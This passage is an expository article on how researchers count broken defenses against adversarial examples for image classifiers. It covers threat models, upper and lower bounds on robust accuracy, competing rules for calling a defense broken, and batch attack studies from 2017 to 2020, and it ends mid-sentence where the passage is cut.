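# Counting broken defenses against adversarial examples: lists, leaderboards and failure rates

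## What a defense claims and what an attack can show

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. The best-studied case is the image classifier, a neural network that gives a picture a label such as "cat" or "truck". A change too small for a person to notice can turn a correct label into a wrong one. Researchers described this effect in neural networks in 2013. Since then they have proposed defenses, which are ways of training a network or processing its inputs that are meant to keep the labels correct.

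Many defenses against adversarial examples did not work. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes the field as a persistent cycle in which researchers propose defenses and later attacks break them. Several groups have tried to count the failures. Any such count depends on what researchers claimed for a defense and what someone else's attack can establish about that claim. An attack can prove a claim of robustness false, but even a determined attacker's failure does not prove it true.

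### The limits on the attacker

Write x for a picture, y for its correct label, f for the classifier and δ for the change, which is one number for each pixel value. In the definition that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, use, the attacker succeeds with any δ for which

f(x + δ) ≠ y and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The norm ‖δ‖ measures the size of the change, and ε is the largest size the attacker may use. Without a limit, the attacker's task is trivial, since the attacker could paste in a picture of something else. ε can also be too large. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who may change every pixel value by more than half its range can turn any picture into a uniform gray, which no classifier can label.

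Researchers usually test defenses on CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes. Each picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three color values per pixel, or 3,072 values in all, each from 0 to 255. The usual limit on an attacker's changes is 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, which measures only the largest change to any single value. A value of 100 may become anything from 92 to 108, and all 3,072 values may change at once. (The limit is written as a fraction because software rescales the values to run from 0 to 1; some papers write 0.031 instead.) Researchers choose limits of this size so that no allowed change alters a picture's correct label.

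The limit is one part of a threat model, the stated conditions under which a defense should hold. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, divide these conditions into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal may be any wrong label or one particular wrong label. The common assumption about knowledge is white-box access, in which the attacker has the network's design, its learned parameters and a full description of the defense. This follows a long-standing principle of cryptography, that security should not depend on keeping the method secret. A defender may still keep secret something easy to replace, such as random numbers newly generated for each input.

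*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) gives an example of a complete claim: 90% accuracy against changes of at most 0.031 in the ℓ∞ norm, when the attacker has full white-box access. Real attackers have no reason to respect such a limit, and Carlini's group calls threat models of this kind highly limited. The argument for using them is that they make a claim precise enough for others to refute.

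### Three common kinds of defense

Adversarial training attacks the network while it learns. At each step of training, a program generates adversarial examples against the current network and then adjusts the network to label them correctly. Mądry's group wrote this as a problem with two nested parts,

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where θ stands for the network's parameters, E for the average over the training pictures and L for the loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse. The inner part is an attacker looking for the most damaging change, and the outer part is ordinary training against that attacker.

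Detection adds a test that rejects suspicious inputs. The attacker then has to mislead the classifier and get past the test with the same input. The test also wrongly rejects some legitimate inputs.

Purification alters every input before it reaches the classifier, to try to remove the attacker's change. PixelDefend (2018) uses a generative model, a network that has learned what ordinary pictures look like, to replace each input with a similar picture that the model assigns a higher probability.

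### Why the published figure is a ceiling

Authors usually report two numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test pictures that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it labels correctly under every change that the threat model allows. Even if the attacker uses only whole-number pixel values, a CIFAR-10 picture can have up to 17^3,072 permitted versions, a 3,780-digit number and far too many to test. Computing the exact robust accuracy is NP-hard even for a network with a single layer, so no known method is fast in general.

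Authors run an attack, count the pictures on which it fails, and publish that count as the robust accuracy. The count includes both the pictures that are safe and those for which an adversarial example exists but the attack missed it. The published figure is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. According to Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, a stronger attack yields a lower figure and a tighter bound.

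A network's measured accuracy under attack can depend heavily on how thoroughly the attack searches. One network trained by Mądry and colleagues correctly labeled 87.3% of unmodified CIFAR-10 test pictures. Under the same limit on changes to the pictures, its accuracy fell to 56.1% against a single-step attack, 50.0% against a similar attack with seven smaller steps, and 45.8% against one with twenty steps. Mądry and colleagues reported the whole series, and their lowest figure has held up well. As of April 2026, the public leaderboard RobustBench lists a network from their paper at 44.04%, while some entries from other papers are at or near zero.

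A mathematical certificate proves that no permitted change to a picture can alter the network's correct answer. Interval bound propagation, one of the simpler techniques, replaces each pixel value with the range of values the attacker could give it, then carries these ranges through the network layer by layer to get a range for each label's score. If the lowest possible score for the correct label is higher than the highest possible score for every other label, the proof succeeds. If the correct label's range overlaps another's, the test is inconclusive, because the ranges grow at every layer and may include scores that no real input produces. The share of pictures with a proof is therefore a lower bound on robust accuracy, whereas an attack gives an upper bound.

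The two bounds are sometimes close. RobustBench lists a small network with a provable robust accuracy of 32.24% and an accuracy of 32.64% under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that testers run without tuning. The gap leaves the network's robustness unresolved on 40 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures. But the network classifies only 44.73% of unmodified pictures correctly, while the top entry on the leaderboard classifies 93.68% correctly and 73.71% under attack. Certification generally requires a network designed or trained to make the proof easier. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) note in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* that adversarially trained networks remain difficult to certify. Most of the strongest defenses in use therefore have an upper bound on their robust accuracy but no useful lower bound.

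A certificate covers only the particular test pictures it was proved for. The proof can also contain mistakes, in the mathematics or in the code, so researchers run attacks on certified networks too. If the certificate is correct, accuracy under attack cannot fall below the certified accuracy. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports that accuracy under AutoAttack was above the certified figure at every size of change.

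### An example with 1,000 pictures

Suppose a defended classifier correctly labels 1,000 test pictures when nobody interferes. The researchers who built it run an attack, find adversarial examples for 300 of the pictures, and publish a robust accuracy of 70%. They have shown that those 300 pictures are unsafe, but they know only that one attack failed on the other 700.

Another group now builds a stronger attack under the same threat model and finds adversarial examples for 700 pictures. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) states the general rule that an attack succeeding on a fraction E of the inputs leaves at most 1 − E of them robust, so here at most 30% are robust. The classifier has not changed, so its robust accuracy was already 30% or less when it was published as 70%. The new attack found adversarial examples that the first evaluation missed.

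Together, the two results may imply an even lower bound. If 50 of the original 300 pictures are not among the later 700, then 750 pictures have a known adversarial example and the bound drops to 25%. Carlini and colleagues recommend counting this way, picture by picture, and calling a picture robust only if every attack on it has failed.

Suppose a third group runs a weak attack that succeeds on 200 pictures. That attack alone would give a robust accuracy of 80%, but the best known value doesn't change, because anyone can still feed the earlier adversarial examples to the classifier and watch it mislabel them. A correct re-evaluation of the same model can lower the best known value but never raise it. If the value seems to rise, either an earlier attacker exceeded ε or tested the wrong copy of the network, or the authors retrained the network and so produced a different model. Only a proof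 can raise the lower end of the range. If a verifier proves that 200 of the pictures are safe, robust accuracy lies between 20% and 25%.

### Rounding the pixels

An attack can be weak for a simple reason, such as taking too few steps. Doldo's group observed that some images need thousands of steps before the label changes. A harder case is a defense that disables the attack without removing the adversarial examples. Rounding pixel values is a simple example.

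*Feature Squeezing* (2017) observes that a classifier doesn't need all 256 levels per color value, and proposes reducing the number of levels to leave an attacker less room. With eight levels, the permitted values are roughly 0, 36, 73, 109, 146, 182, 219 and 255. Every value from 92 to 127 becomes 109, so an attacker who changes a value of 100 by up to 8 has no effect on what the classifier receives.

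Now consider how the usual attack searches. Projected gradient descent computes the gradient of the loss, which gives for each pixel value the rate at which the loss would rise if that value rose a little. It then moves every value one small step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls back any value that has gone past ε, and repeats:

δ ← P(δ + α · sign(∇L)),

with α the step size and P the pulling back. Put rounding in front of the network and this procedure stalls. Nudging a value from 100 to 100.1 leaves the rounded value at 109, so the loss does not move and the gradient is zero. The same holds for practically every value in the picture. The attack stays at its starting point however many steps it takes, and the evaluation reports a robust accuracy close to the clean accuracy.

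Rounding may not make the network any safer. A value of 90 rounds to 73 and a value of 95 rounds to 109, so a change of 5 becomes a change of 36. An attacker who can change each value by at most 8 can push 112 of the 256 possible values across a rounding threshold. But the attacker has lost a way to find out which values to push. This is gradient masking, in which gradient-based attacks fail but the adversarial examples remain. Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" when the defense's design causes the masking.

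Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) treated the missing gradients as a strength. In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, they tested rounding and several more elaborate treatments of the input, and credited the success of the best ones to randomness and to an attacker's inability to differentiate through them. Athalye's group got around the rounding by sending the picture through it as normal to obtain the loss, then computing the gradient as if the rounding were not there. Since a rounded picture resembles the original, the resulting direction is only somewhat wrong, which is good enough over many steps. With this method, plus averaging to deal with the randomness, they reduced the strongest of the defenses in Guo's paper to 0% accuracy at the smallest size of change the paper had considered.

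Rounding does have some effect, though. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested it with a different attack, which restarted many times from random points and checked after each step whether the rounded version of the current picture had the wrong label. On CIFAR-10 with eight levels, the attack succeeded on every picture tried from a sample of 100. But the changes it needed were on average more than four times as large as without the defense (0.945 against 0.214 in the ℓ2 norm, the straight-line distance between the two pictures). He, Wei and colleagues judged changes of that size still imperceptible. A modest claim that the defense works against changes under a tight enough limit might have been true.

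### Adaptive attacks

Both groups studied how a particular defense worked and built an attack for it, which is called an adaptive attack. Carlini (2018), in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, uses a toy cipher to explain why defenses must be tested this way. Someone encrypts messages by shifting every letter 13 places, and an attacker reads them by shifting back 13. If the designer changes the shift to 14, the old attack fails, but the new cipher is just as weak.

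Gradient masking can leave signs. Thermometer encoding, which is similar to rounding, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. Combined with adversarial training, it kept 80% accuracy under the white-box attack in its original evaluation. Adversarial examples made on a different network, without access to the defended one, cut accuracy to 67%. An attacker with full access can do anything an attacker without access can, so the white-box attack must have been too weak. An adaptive attack by Athalye and colleagues cut accuracy to 30%. Their paper lists five such warning signs. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) found in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had come to treat the list as a sufficient test, but that masking can occur without any of the signs.

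By 2020, nearly all authors tried adaptive attacks on their own defenses, but these tests often missed failures. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past all thirteen recent defenses they picked, using tools already in the literature, even though almost all of those defenses had come with an adaptive evaluation. A common mistake in those evaluations was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defense without asking how the new defense differed. No single strategy worked against all thirteen, and Tramèr's group concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. A standard test, run the same way on every defense, will therefore miss some failures.

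A single successful attack breaks a defense, so showing that a defense works means ruling out every attack, including those nobody has thought of yet. Without a certificate, researchers cannot do this before they publish. A defense's failure therefore comes to light later, if at all, usually in a paper by other people, while the original figure stays in print. A defense that has survived ten serious attempts and one that nobody has tried to attack can have the same number in their abstracts. To tell them apart, a reader needs a record of who checked which defense and what they found, and the lists, leaderboards and tallies are attempts to keep one.

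## When a defense counts as broken, and what is being counted

Researchers have no common rule for how far a defense's robust accuracy must fall before it counts as broken. Four plausible rules give counts of six, three, three and one when applied to the same six defenses. The total also depends on whether the count is of papers, defenses or trained models, because one paper may propose several defenses and each defense may have several released models.

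### Four rules

Let c be the robust accuracy that the authors claimed, and r the lowest figure that anyone has since measured under the same threat model. Let a be the clean accuracy, and b the robust accuracy of the same model without the component that the authors added. The four rules are:

- below the claim: r < c
- below half of clean accuracy: r < a/2
- no gain over the same model without the component: r ≤ b
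- near zero: r ≈ 0

Tramèr and colleagues judged thirteen defenses against the claims in each defense's paper, under that paper's threat model, and wrote that reducing accuracy to 0% was not their goal. Judging defenses by their claims fits the idea that a claim should be precise enough to refute. But most claimed figures are upper bounds on accuracy under attack, and almost any better attack will lower them a little. Unless the rule requires a minimum drop, it will in time count nearly every uncertified defense as broken. An accuracy near 50% measured on 1,000 pictures also has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so a second test on different pictures can come out lower by chance, even if the attack is no better.

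The half-clean rule comes from *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for AI programs that attack defenses. It doesn't depend on a claimed robust accuracy, so a tester can apply it to any model in the same way. But a defense can count as broken under this rule even if its claimed robust accuracy is correct. Croce and Hein, whose tests appear below, list one defense with a clean accuracy of 78.91% and a claimed robust accuracy of 37.40%, which is less than half the clean accuracy (39.46%). The rule is also easier to pass for models with poor clean accuracy. The small certified network from the previous section passes easily with 32.64% accuracy under attack, because it labels only 44.73% of unmodified pictures correctly.

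*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) studied defenses that do extra computation on each input, such as purification, and reported each defense's accuracy beside that of the underlying model alone. A defense that does no better than the underlying model adds computation but no robustness. This comparison tests only the added component, so a model that fails it may still be very robust. For example, the second-ranked CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench consists of the top-ranked network plus an operation called MeanSparse. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 75.28%, against 73.71% for the network alone, but a gradient attack adapted to MeanSparse lowered it to 73.10%. If a defense must improve on its underlying model, this entry counts as a failure despite ranking second on the leaderboard.

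The near-zero rule needs a threshold. On CIFAR-10, one option is 10% accuracy under attack. The dataset has ten equally common classes, so a program that answers "cat" to every picture is right 10% of the time, and no attack can lower that. A defense that scores below 10% does worse than this program. A stricter threshold of 1% would leave almost no room to argue that any robustness remains.

### Six defenses under the four rules

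Mądry's network uses plain adversarial training. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) presents a version of the same method that needs less computation. In *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (2019), Kumari, Singh and colleagues further train an adversarially trained network so that its inner layers also resist small changes. In *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Mustafa, Khan and colleagues train a network to keep its internal representations of different classes far apart.

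*Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks* (Kang, Ding and colleagues, 2021) adds a layer that solves a differential equation and is designed so that small disturbances in its input die out. The sixth defense, k-winners-take-all (Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, 2020), keeps only the largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the picture can alter which outputs are kept, so the gradient at one point is a poor guide to nearby points.

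The claims for Mądry, Kumari and Mustafa come from RobustML, a community list of defenses and the attacks on them. Those for Free and k-winners-take-all come from the original papers, as reported in Croce and Hein's *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020). The later figures are RobustBench's best known robust accuracies as of April 2026. The exception is the second neural ODE row, where the claim comes from Kang's paper and the later figure from a new test by Croce, Gowal and colleagues. All figures are percentages on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ limit of about 8/255, and "near zero" means below 1%.

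| Defense | Claim | Later figure | Half of clean | Without the component | Below claim | Below half of clean | No gain | Near zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 46 | 44.04 | 43.57 | 0.0 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Free | 46.19 | 41.47 | 43.06 | 0.0 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kumari | 53.82 | 49.12 | 43.90 | Unknown | Yes | No | Probably not | No |
| Mustafa | 32.32 | 0.28 | 44.58 | 0.01 | Yes | Yes | Yes, in effect | Yes |
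| Kang, RobustBench model | No matching claim | 64.20 | 46.87 | 66.56 | – | No | Yes | No |
| Kang, model in the paper | 57.76 | 52.2 | 42.59 | 53.9 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| k-winners-take-all | 52.4 | 7.40 | 39.64 | Unknown | Yes | Yes | Yes, on another network | No |

If Kang's defense is counted once, all six defenses fall below their claims. If a break also requires a drop of at least 10 points, only Mustafa's defense and k-winners-take-all count as broken. Three defenses are broken under the half-clean rule and three under the no-gain rule. Two of them are the same, but the third is Free under the half-clean rule and Kang's under the no-gain rule. Only Mustafa's defense is near zero, though k-winners-take-all also qualifies if the threshold is 10%. This selection of six brings out the differences between the rules, so the proportions can't be generalized to other defenses.

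The half-clean rule is least convincing when applied to Free. Free's accuracy under attack is 1.59 points below half its clean accuracy, while that of Mądry's network is 0.47 points above half. Few researchers would call one broken and the other sound. Free still labels 41.47% of the pictures correctly under attack, while an undefended network gets none right, and it was designed to match ordinary adversarial training in roughly a seventh of the time.

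That purpose also raises the question of which baseline the no-gain rule should use. Free scores more than 41 points higher than a model with no adversarial training, but 2.57 points lower than Mądry's network, which has the same architecture and uses ordinary adversarial training. The 2.57 points are what a user gives up for faster training, and they are a poor reason to call the method broken.

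Two other entries in the no-gain column are judgment calls. Kumari's team started from an adversarially trained network, so the finished model should be compared with that one, but the starting network's robust accuracy under the same attacks is missing. The finished model is 5.08 points above Mądry's, so a gain seems likely. Mustafa's 0.28% is higher than the 0.01% that the paper reports for an undefended network, but the difference is 27 pictures in 10,000, which a sensible version of the rule would ignore.

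### Whether the claim and the later figure belong to the same model

A drop in accuracy shows that the original claim was wrong only if both figures are for the same trained network under the same limit. Croce and Hein tested publicly released copies of all the models in the table except Kang's, and RobustBench lists their AutoAttack figures. The original claims do not match these networks and limits as closely.

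For k-winners-take-all, the claim and the later figure do use the same limit, 0.031, and Croce and Hein report both for a released DenseNet-121. RobustBench's 7.40% comes from one run of a gradient attack combined with 30 restarts of Square Attack, which searches at random and uses no gradients. The verdict in the no-gain column, however, is about a different network, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 that uses the same component. Tramèr and colleagues attacked it by averaging gradients over 20,000 random points around each picture. Its accuracy fell from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16%, and they concluded that the component made adversarial training worse.

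Kumari's clean accuracy is 87.8% in both places, so the network is probably the same, but the perturbation limits differ. RobustML records the claim at a limit of 0.03, or 7.65/255, while the later test allowed 8/255. The looser limit helps the attacker and may account for a little of the drop. Croce and Hein also give the claimed accuracy as 53.04%, not 53.82%, which would reduce the drop from 4.70 to 3.92 points.

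Mądry's paper reports a clean accuracy of 87.3% for its larger network, while the RobustBench copy has 87.14%, so the two may be separate training runs. RobustML's claim of 46% appears to be the paper's 45.8%, rounded, but Croce and Hein record 47.04%. The drop is therefore between 1.8 and 3 points, depending on which figure counts as the claim. The claim for Free is similarly unclear, because its paper also reports 48.03% for a network of the same architecture under a 20-step attack.

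The records for Mustafa's defense disagree the most. RobustML lists 32.32% robust and 90.62% clean accuracy, while RobustBench lists 89.16% clean accuracy. The paper's main results, at a perturbation limit of 0.03, are 46.7% robust and 91.89% clean accuracy with adversarial training, and 27.2% and 90.45% without it. It is unclear from these numbers whether the claim and the test concern the same network, but this hardly affects the verdict because robust accuracy fell by 32 points to almost zero.

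Matching Kang's paper to its RobustBench entry by title would compare two different models. The paper reports a robust accuracy of 57.76% for a model built on a weaker network. The RobustBench entry, at 64.20%, adds the neural ODE layer to a network by Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues from *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), which has a robust accuracy of 66.56% on its own. Someone who matched the two by title would mistake the rise from 57.76% to 64.20% for evidence that the paper's claim had held up.

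On the weaker network, the claim failed because most of the pictures in Kang's team's transfer test were unmodified. The team ran AutoAttack on the defended model directly, and also ran it on the underlying network and fed the results to the defended model. By default, AutoAttack returns the original picture whenever it finds no adversarial example or the network already gets the picture wrong. Croce, Gowal and colleagues instead attacked the underlying network on every picture, pushing its error as high as they could whether or not the label had changed. On 1,000 pictures, the defended model's accuracy was 60.9% with the original kind of transfer and 52.2% with the new one, below the underlying network's 53.9%.

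### Cases the rules leave open

Mądry and colleagues trained a network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) attacked it with changes that exceeded this limit, measuring them instead by the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes. The two measures can rank the same changes in opposite order. Shifting all 784 pixels by 0.3 is within the original limit but has an ℓ1 size of about 235. Turning ten black pixels white has an ℓ1 size of only 10 but breaks the original limit, because each of those pixels changes by 1.

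A successful attack of the second kind does not refute Mądry's claim, but it is evidence against reading that claim as covering every change that looks small. The 2017 paper acknowledges that the network is expected to do poorly beyond 0.3, because it was trained only up to that limit, and reports that retraining it for larger limits failed. A fair record would list the result under its own threat model and leave the original verdict unchanged.

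Testers can also step outside a defense's threat model by accident if they use the same limit for every defense. AutoAdvExBench allows changes of up to 8/255 on every CIFAR-10 defense, whatever limit its authors claimed. Chen and colleagues reported 34.5% accuracy for one of their defenses at 2/255 and 11% at 8/255. Croce, Gowal and colleagues attacked it at 2/255, where the reported result was strongest, and still reduced its accuracy to 5.6%. Their result refutes the 34.5% claim, which a low score at 8/255 could not have done.

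Yoon and colleagues proposed a purification method in 2021 and reported 69.71% accuracy under attack. Attacks by Croce, Gowal and colleagues reduced this to 33.7%, less than half the claim. The underlying network was unprotected and scored 0.0%, so purification had made about a third of the pictures resistant to the attacks tried. The defense therefore counts as broken when judged against its claim, but not under the no-gain or near-zero rules.

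It also counts as broken under the half-clean rule, even without a published clean accuracy. An attacker can leave a picture unchanged, so clean accuracy cannot be lower than robust accuracy. If the authors measured 69.71% under attack, their clean accuracy was at least that, and half of it is at least 34.86%.

A yes-or-no entry leaves out most of this. A more useful record would give the claim, the new figure and the figure without the component, so that readers can apply their own rule for what counts as broken. It would also include running time. Yoon's method took 176 times as long per picture as the network alone, while Mądry's plain adversarial training does better with no extra work at test time.

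*Patched defenses.* After a defense is broken, its authors may change the method and publish a new version, as happened with Sabre, a defense from 2024. The patched version is a different model, so neither the original claim nor the attack that broke it is much evidence of how robust the new version is. Tramèr and colleagues similarly say that their attacks do not show the underlying techniques to be worthless, since some other version might still help.

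Attackers sometimes anticipate a patch. One of the thirteen defenses, a classifier that relied on random sampling, mislabeled unmodified pictures 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could win by submitting the same picture repeatedly. Its designers could have fixed this by drawing more samples, though that would have slowed classification, so Tramèr's group looked for an attack that did not depend on luck.

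Anyone who counts broken defenses has to state which version of each defense they counted. Suppose testers break eight defenses out of ten, and two of the eight then receive patches that nobody tests. The failure rate is 80% for the original versions. Among the latest versions, six are broken, two have withstood testing and two are untested, so the failure rate is 75% of those tested or 60% of all ten. If someone later breaks both patches, a list that adds up breaks will show ten, although two of the original ten defenses were never broken.

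### Papers, defenses, models and code

A defense is a method that a paper proposes. People often also use the word for the paper itself, for a trained model (one particular set of parameters learned with that method), or for an implementation (code that carries out the method, written by the authors or by someone else).

Even in a carefully assembled collection, the count can depend on whether one counts papers, implementations or trained models. The 51 real-world implementations in AutoAdvExBench come from 46 papers and 40 code repositories, because some papers contain several defenses and other programmers have rewritten some of the authors' code. RobustML has a separate row for each dataset covered by a defense's claims, so one paper on provable robustness fills three rows. RobustBench ranks trained models, and Rebuffi's paper has five entries in its CIFAR-10 table. These models differ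 in network size and extra training data, and their robust accuracies range from 56.66% to 66.56%.

The same rule can also count one model from a paper as broken and another as unbroken. Croce and Hein tested two models that Pang and colleagues had released with *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness* (2020), one with adversarial training and one without. The adversarially trained model's robust accuracy fell from a claimed 55.0% to 43.48%, which is still above half of its clean accuracy. The other model's fell from 31.4% to 0.00%. RobustBench's table has only the adversarially trained model, so a reader who applies the half-clean rule to the leaderboard will count the paper's defense as unbroken.

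An invented example shows how much this can change a failure rate. Three papers propose defenses, and testers check everything in them with the same attacks and the same rule.

- Paper A proposes one defense and releases five trained models of it, all run by one program. None of the five breaks.
- Paper B proposes a detector and a purifier, with one model and one program for each. The detector breaks and the purifier holds.
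- Paper C proposes one defense with one trained model, which breaks. Three other groups have rewritten its code to run the same model, so there are four programs, and the attack works on all of them.

| Unit | Total | Broken | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper, if any of its defenses breaks | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| Paper, only if all of its defenses break | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| Defense | 4 | 2 | 50% |
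| Trained model | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| Implementation | 7 | 5 | 71% |

Every row uses the same attack results. Neither the count of models nor the count of implementations measures how often new ideas for defenses fail. Paper A counts five times in the first because its authors released five sizes of network, and Paper C counts four times in the second because other people reimplemented it.

When the defense is the unit being counted, someone has to decide when two methods are different enough to count separately. Dozens of papers vary the details of adversarial training. Carlini, Rando and colleagues kept only a few of these in their benchmark, reasoning that an attack on one would very likely work on the others. Tramèr's group also chose only one defense where several rested on the same idea. Merging similar methods keeps one popular idea from dominating a count, and it can raise the failure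 rate if that idea mostly withstands attacks. RobustBench lists the variants separately, and many of its CIFAR-10 entries are adversarially trained networks. Its table would therefore give a lower failure rate than a collection of diverse methods, even if every individual verdict were the same.

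## Attack papers that test many defenses at once

Most attack papers test a single defense, which the attackers may have picked because it looked weak. A batch test covers a set of defenses and reports the result for each, including any that the attacks fail to break. If the testers choose the set before they start attacking, the share they break is some evidence of how often defenses of that kind fail.

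### Ten detectors in 2017

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detection methods that seven papers had proposed over about a year. They got past all ten, with and without full access to the defended system.

The designers of such detectors assumed that adversarial examples differ measurably from ordinary pictures. An attacker who knows what a detector measures can add that measurement to the loss and search for a picture that the classifier mislabels and the detector does not flag. Carlini and Wagner spent most of their effort finding a suitable loss for each detector. They concluded that the properties researchers had believed intrinsic to adversarial examples were not intrinsic to them.

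The result can be counted as ten broken detectors or as seven broken papers. It also dates from 2017, a year in which the share of defenses with an adaptive evaluation was close to zero according to Tramèr and colleagues, so most of these detectors had never been tested against an attacker who knew about them.

### The defenses at ICLR 2018

The next batch came from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. Athalye and colleagues took all the accepted defenses that claimed white-box robustness without a certificate. This rule excluded two papers with provable claims and one that claimed robustness only against attackers without access to the network, which left nine. One of the nine, on a measure called local intrinsic dimensionality, had proposed a way to recognize adversarial examples, and its authors said in correspondence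 that they did not intend it as a defense.

Each defense faced attacks under its own threat model. The accuracies below are for each defense without any adversarial training that its authors recommended adding. ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Defense | What it does | Dataset | Accuracy under attack | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns pixel values into rows of ones and zeros | CIFAR-10 | 0% | Broken |
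| Input transformations (Guo) | Alters the picture, partly at random | ImageNet | 0% | Broken |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Measures an input's distance to its neighbors | CIFAR-10 | 5% | Broken |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off parts of the network at random | CIFAR-10 | 0% | Broken |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the picture's size and position at random | ImageNet | 0% | Broken |
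| PixelDefend | Replaces the picture with a more probable one | CIFAR-10 | 9% | Broken |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the picture with one from a generator | MNIST | 55% | Partly broken |
| Adversarial training (Mądry) | Trains on adversarial examples | CIFAR-10 | 47% | Held |
| Cascade adversarial training | Trains on examples made for an earlier network | CIFAR-10 | 15% | Held |

Several of the original evaluations had used or considered attacks close to the one that worked. The evaluation of stochastic activation pruning used a single gradient step. Because the network behaves differently on every run, one gradient describes only one random draw. Athalye and colleagues averaged ten gradients at each step and took many steps. The designers of random resizing had considered an attack that covered more of the random choices, but dismissed it as computationally impossible. Their strongest attack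 left the network with 32.8% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 0% by averaging over the random choices, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the network misclassified the picture ten times out of ten.

Defense-GAN was the one defense that the attackers only partly broke. It uses a generator, a network that produces pictures of digits, and replaces each input with the closest picture the generator can make. The attackers found adversarial examples among the generator's own outputs. A perfect version of the defense would leave these unchanged and score 0%. The real program searches imperfectly and often lands on a different picture, which happens to spoil the attack. A second attack, adapted to the real program, succeeded 45% of the time, so the program still labeled 55% of the pictures correctly even though the idea behind it had failed completely.

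Four of the six papers whose defenses were fully broken had suggested combining the defense with adversarial training, and the study gives results for two of these combinations. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training kept 30% accuracy under attack, less than adversarial training alone, and adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network did not improve its accuracy under attack.

The claim for cascade adversarial training held up mainly because it was so modest. The paper had already reported that a strong attack left the network with 16% accuracy at a perturbation limit of 0.015, about half the usual limit. Mądry's network gets over 70% at that limit, but a count of claims that held up gives the two papers equal credit.

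Only four of the nine papers had complete source code available at the time, and Athalye and colleagues published their own reimplementations of the defenses. For PixelDefend they substituted a related generative model because a trained copy of it was available. A defense's authors could reasonably have objected to some of the verdicts and asked for a test of the original. But the faults lay in how the defenses worked, and a more faithful copy of stochastic activation pruning, for example, would probably not have resisted an attack that averages gradients.

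### Seven broken, out of eight or nine

Later papers credit the 2018 study with breaking either seven or eight defenses. The first version, posted in February 2018, examined eight defenses and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The final version adds cascade adversarial training, for a total of nine. Both versions count seven broken defenses, so a paper that says eight has probably used the number examined in the first version. A strict reader could also count six by excluding either Defense-GAN, which was only partly broken, or local intrinsic dimensionality, which was not meant as a defense.

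The number of papers left out also differs between sources. A chart in Carlini's talk *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples* shows seven broken defenses, two correct ones and four out of scope, but the published study lists only three exclusions. The study tested nine papers, so the conference accepted either twelve or thirteen of this kind.

### Thirteen defenses, most of them already attacked by their authors

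By 2020 most authors were attacking their own defenses. In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, Carlini (2020) writes that he had expected to find undeniable progress. But he and three colleagues spent two months attacking thirteen defenses they had chosen, and broke all of them.

Tramèr and colleagues selected defenses by hand rather than testing every published one. Each paper had to have been accepted at a leading conference (ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS) and to illustrate a distinct idea. They chose some defenses for looking doubtful and others for looking strong. ME-Net resembled defenses that had already failed, but its authors had tested it thoroughly. The evaluation of asymmetrical adversarial training seemed to have no flaws, and the attackers at first expected that defense to hold. They report on every defense they selected, so the results don't leave out any that survived.

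But the thirteen defenses are less varied than the selection rule suggests. Three are ensembles, which combine several networks, and the group picked the second after seeing the first fail. Two detectors use nearly the same idea, that adversarial examples react differently to random noise. Three of the thirteen papers have the same first author.

By Carlini's count, all but three of the thirteen defense papers already included an adaptive attack by their own authors. The attack paper identifies the three exceptions as a defense based on a Fourier transform, the alternative training loss by Pang and colleagues, and EMPIR, an ensemble of networks with reduced numerical precision. EMPIR is a borderline case because its authors' code did include a workaround for the rounding inside the networks.

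The results fall into three groups:

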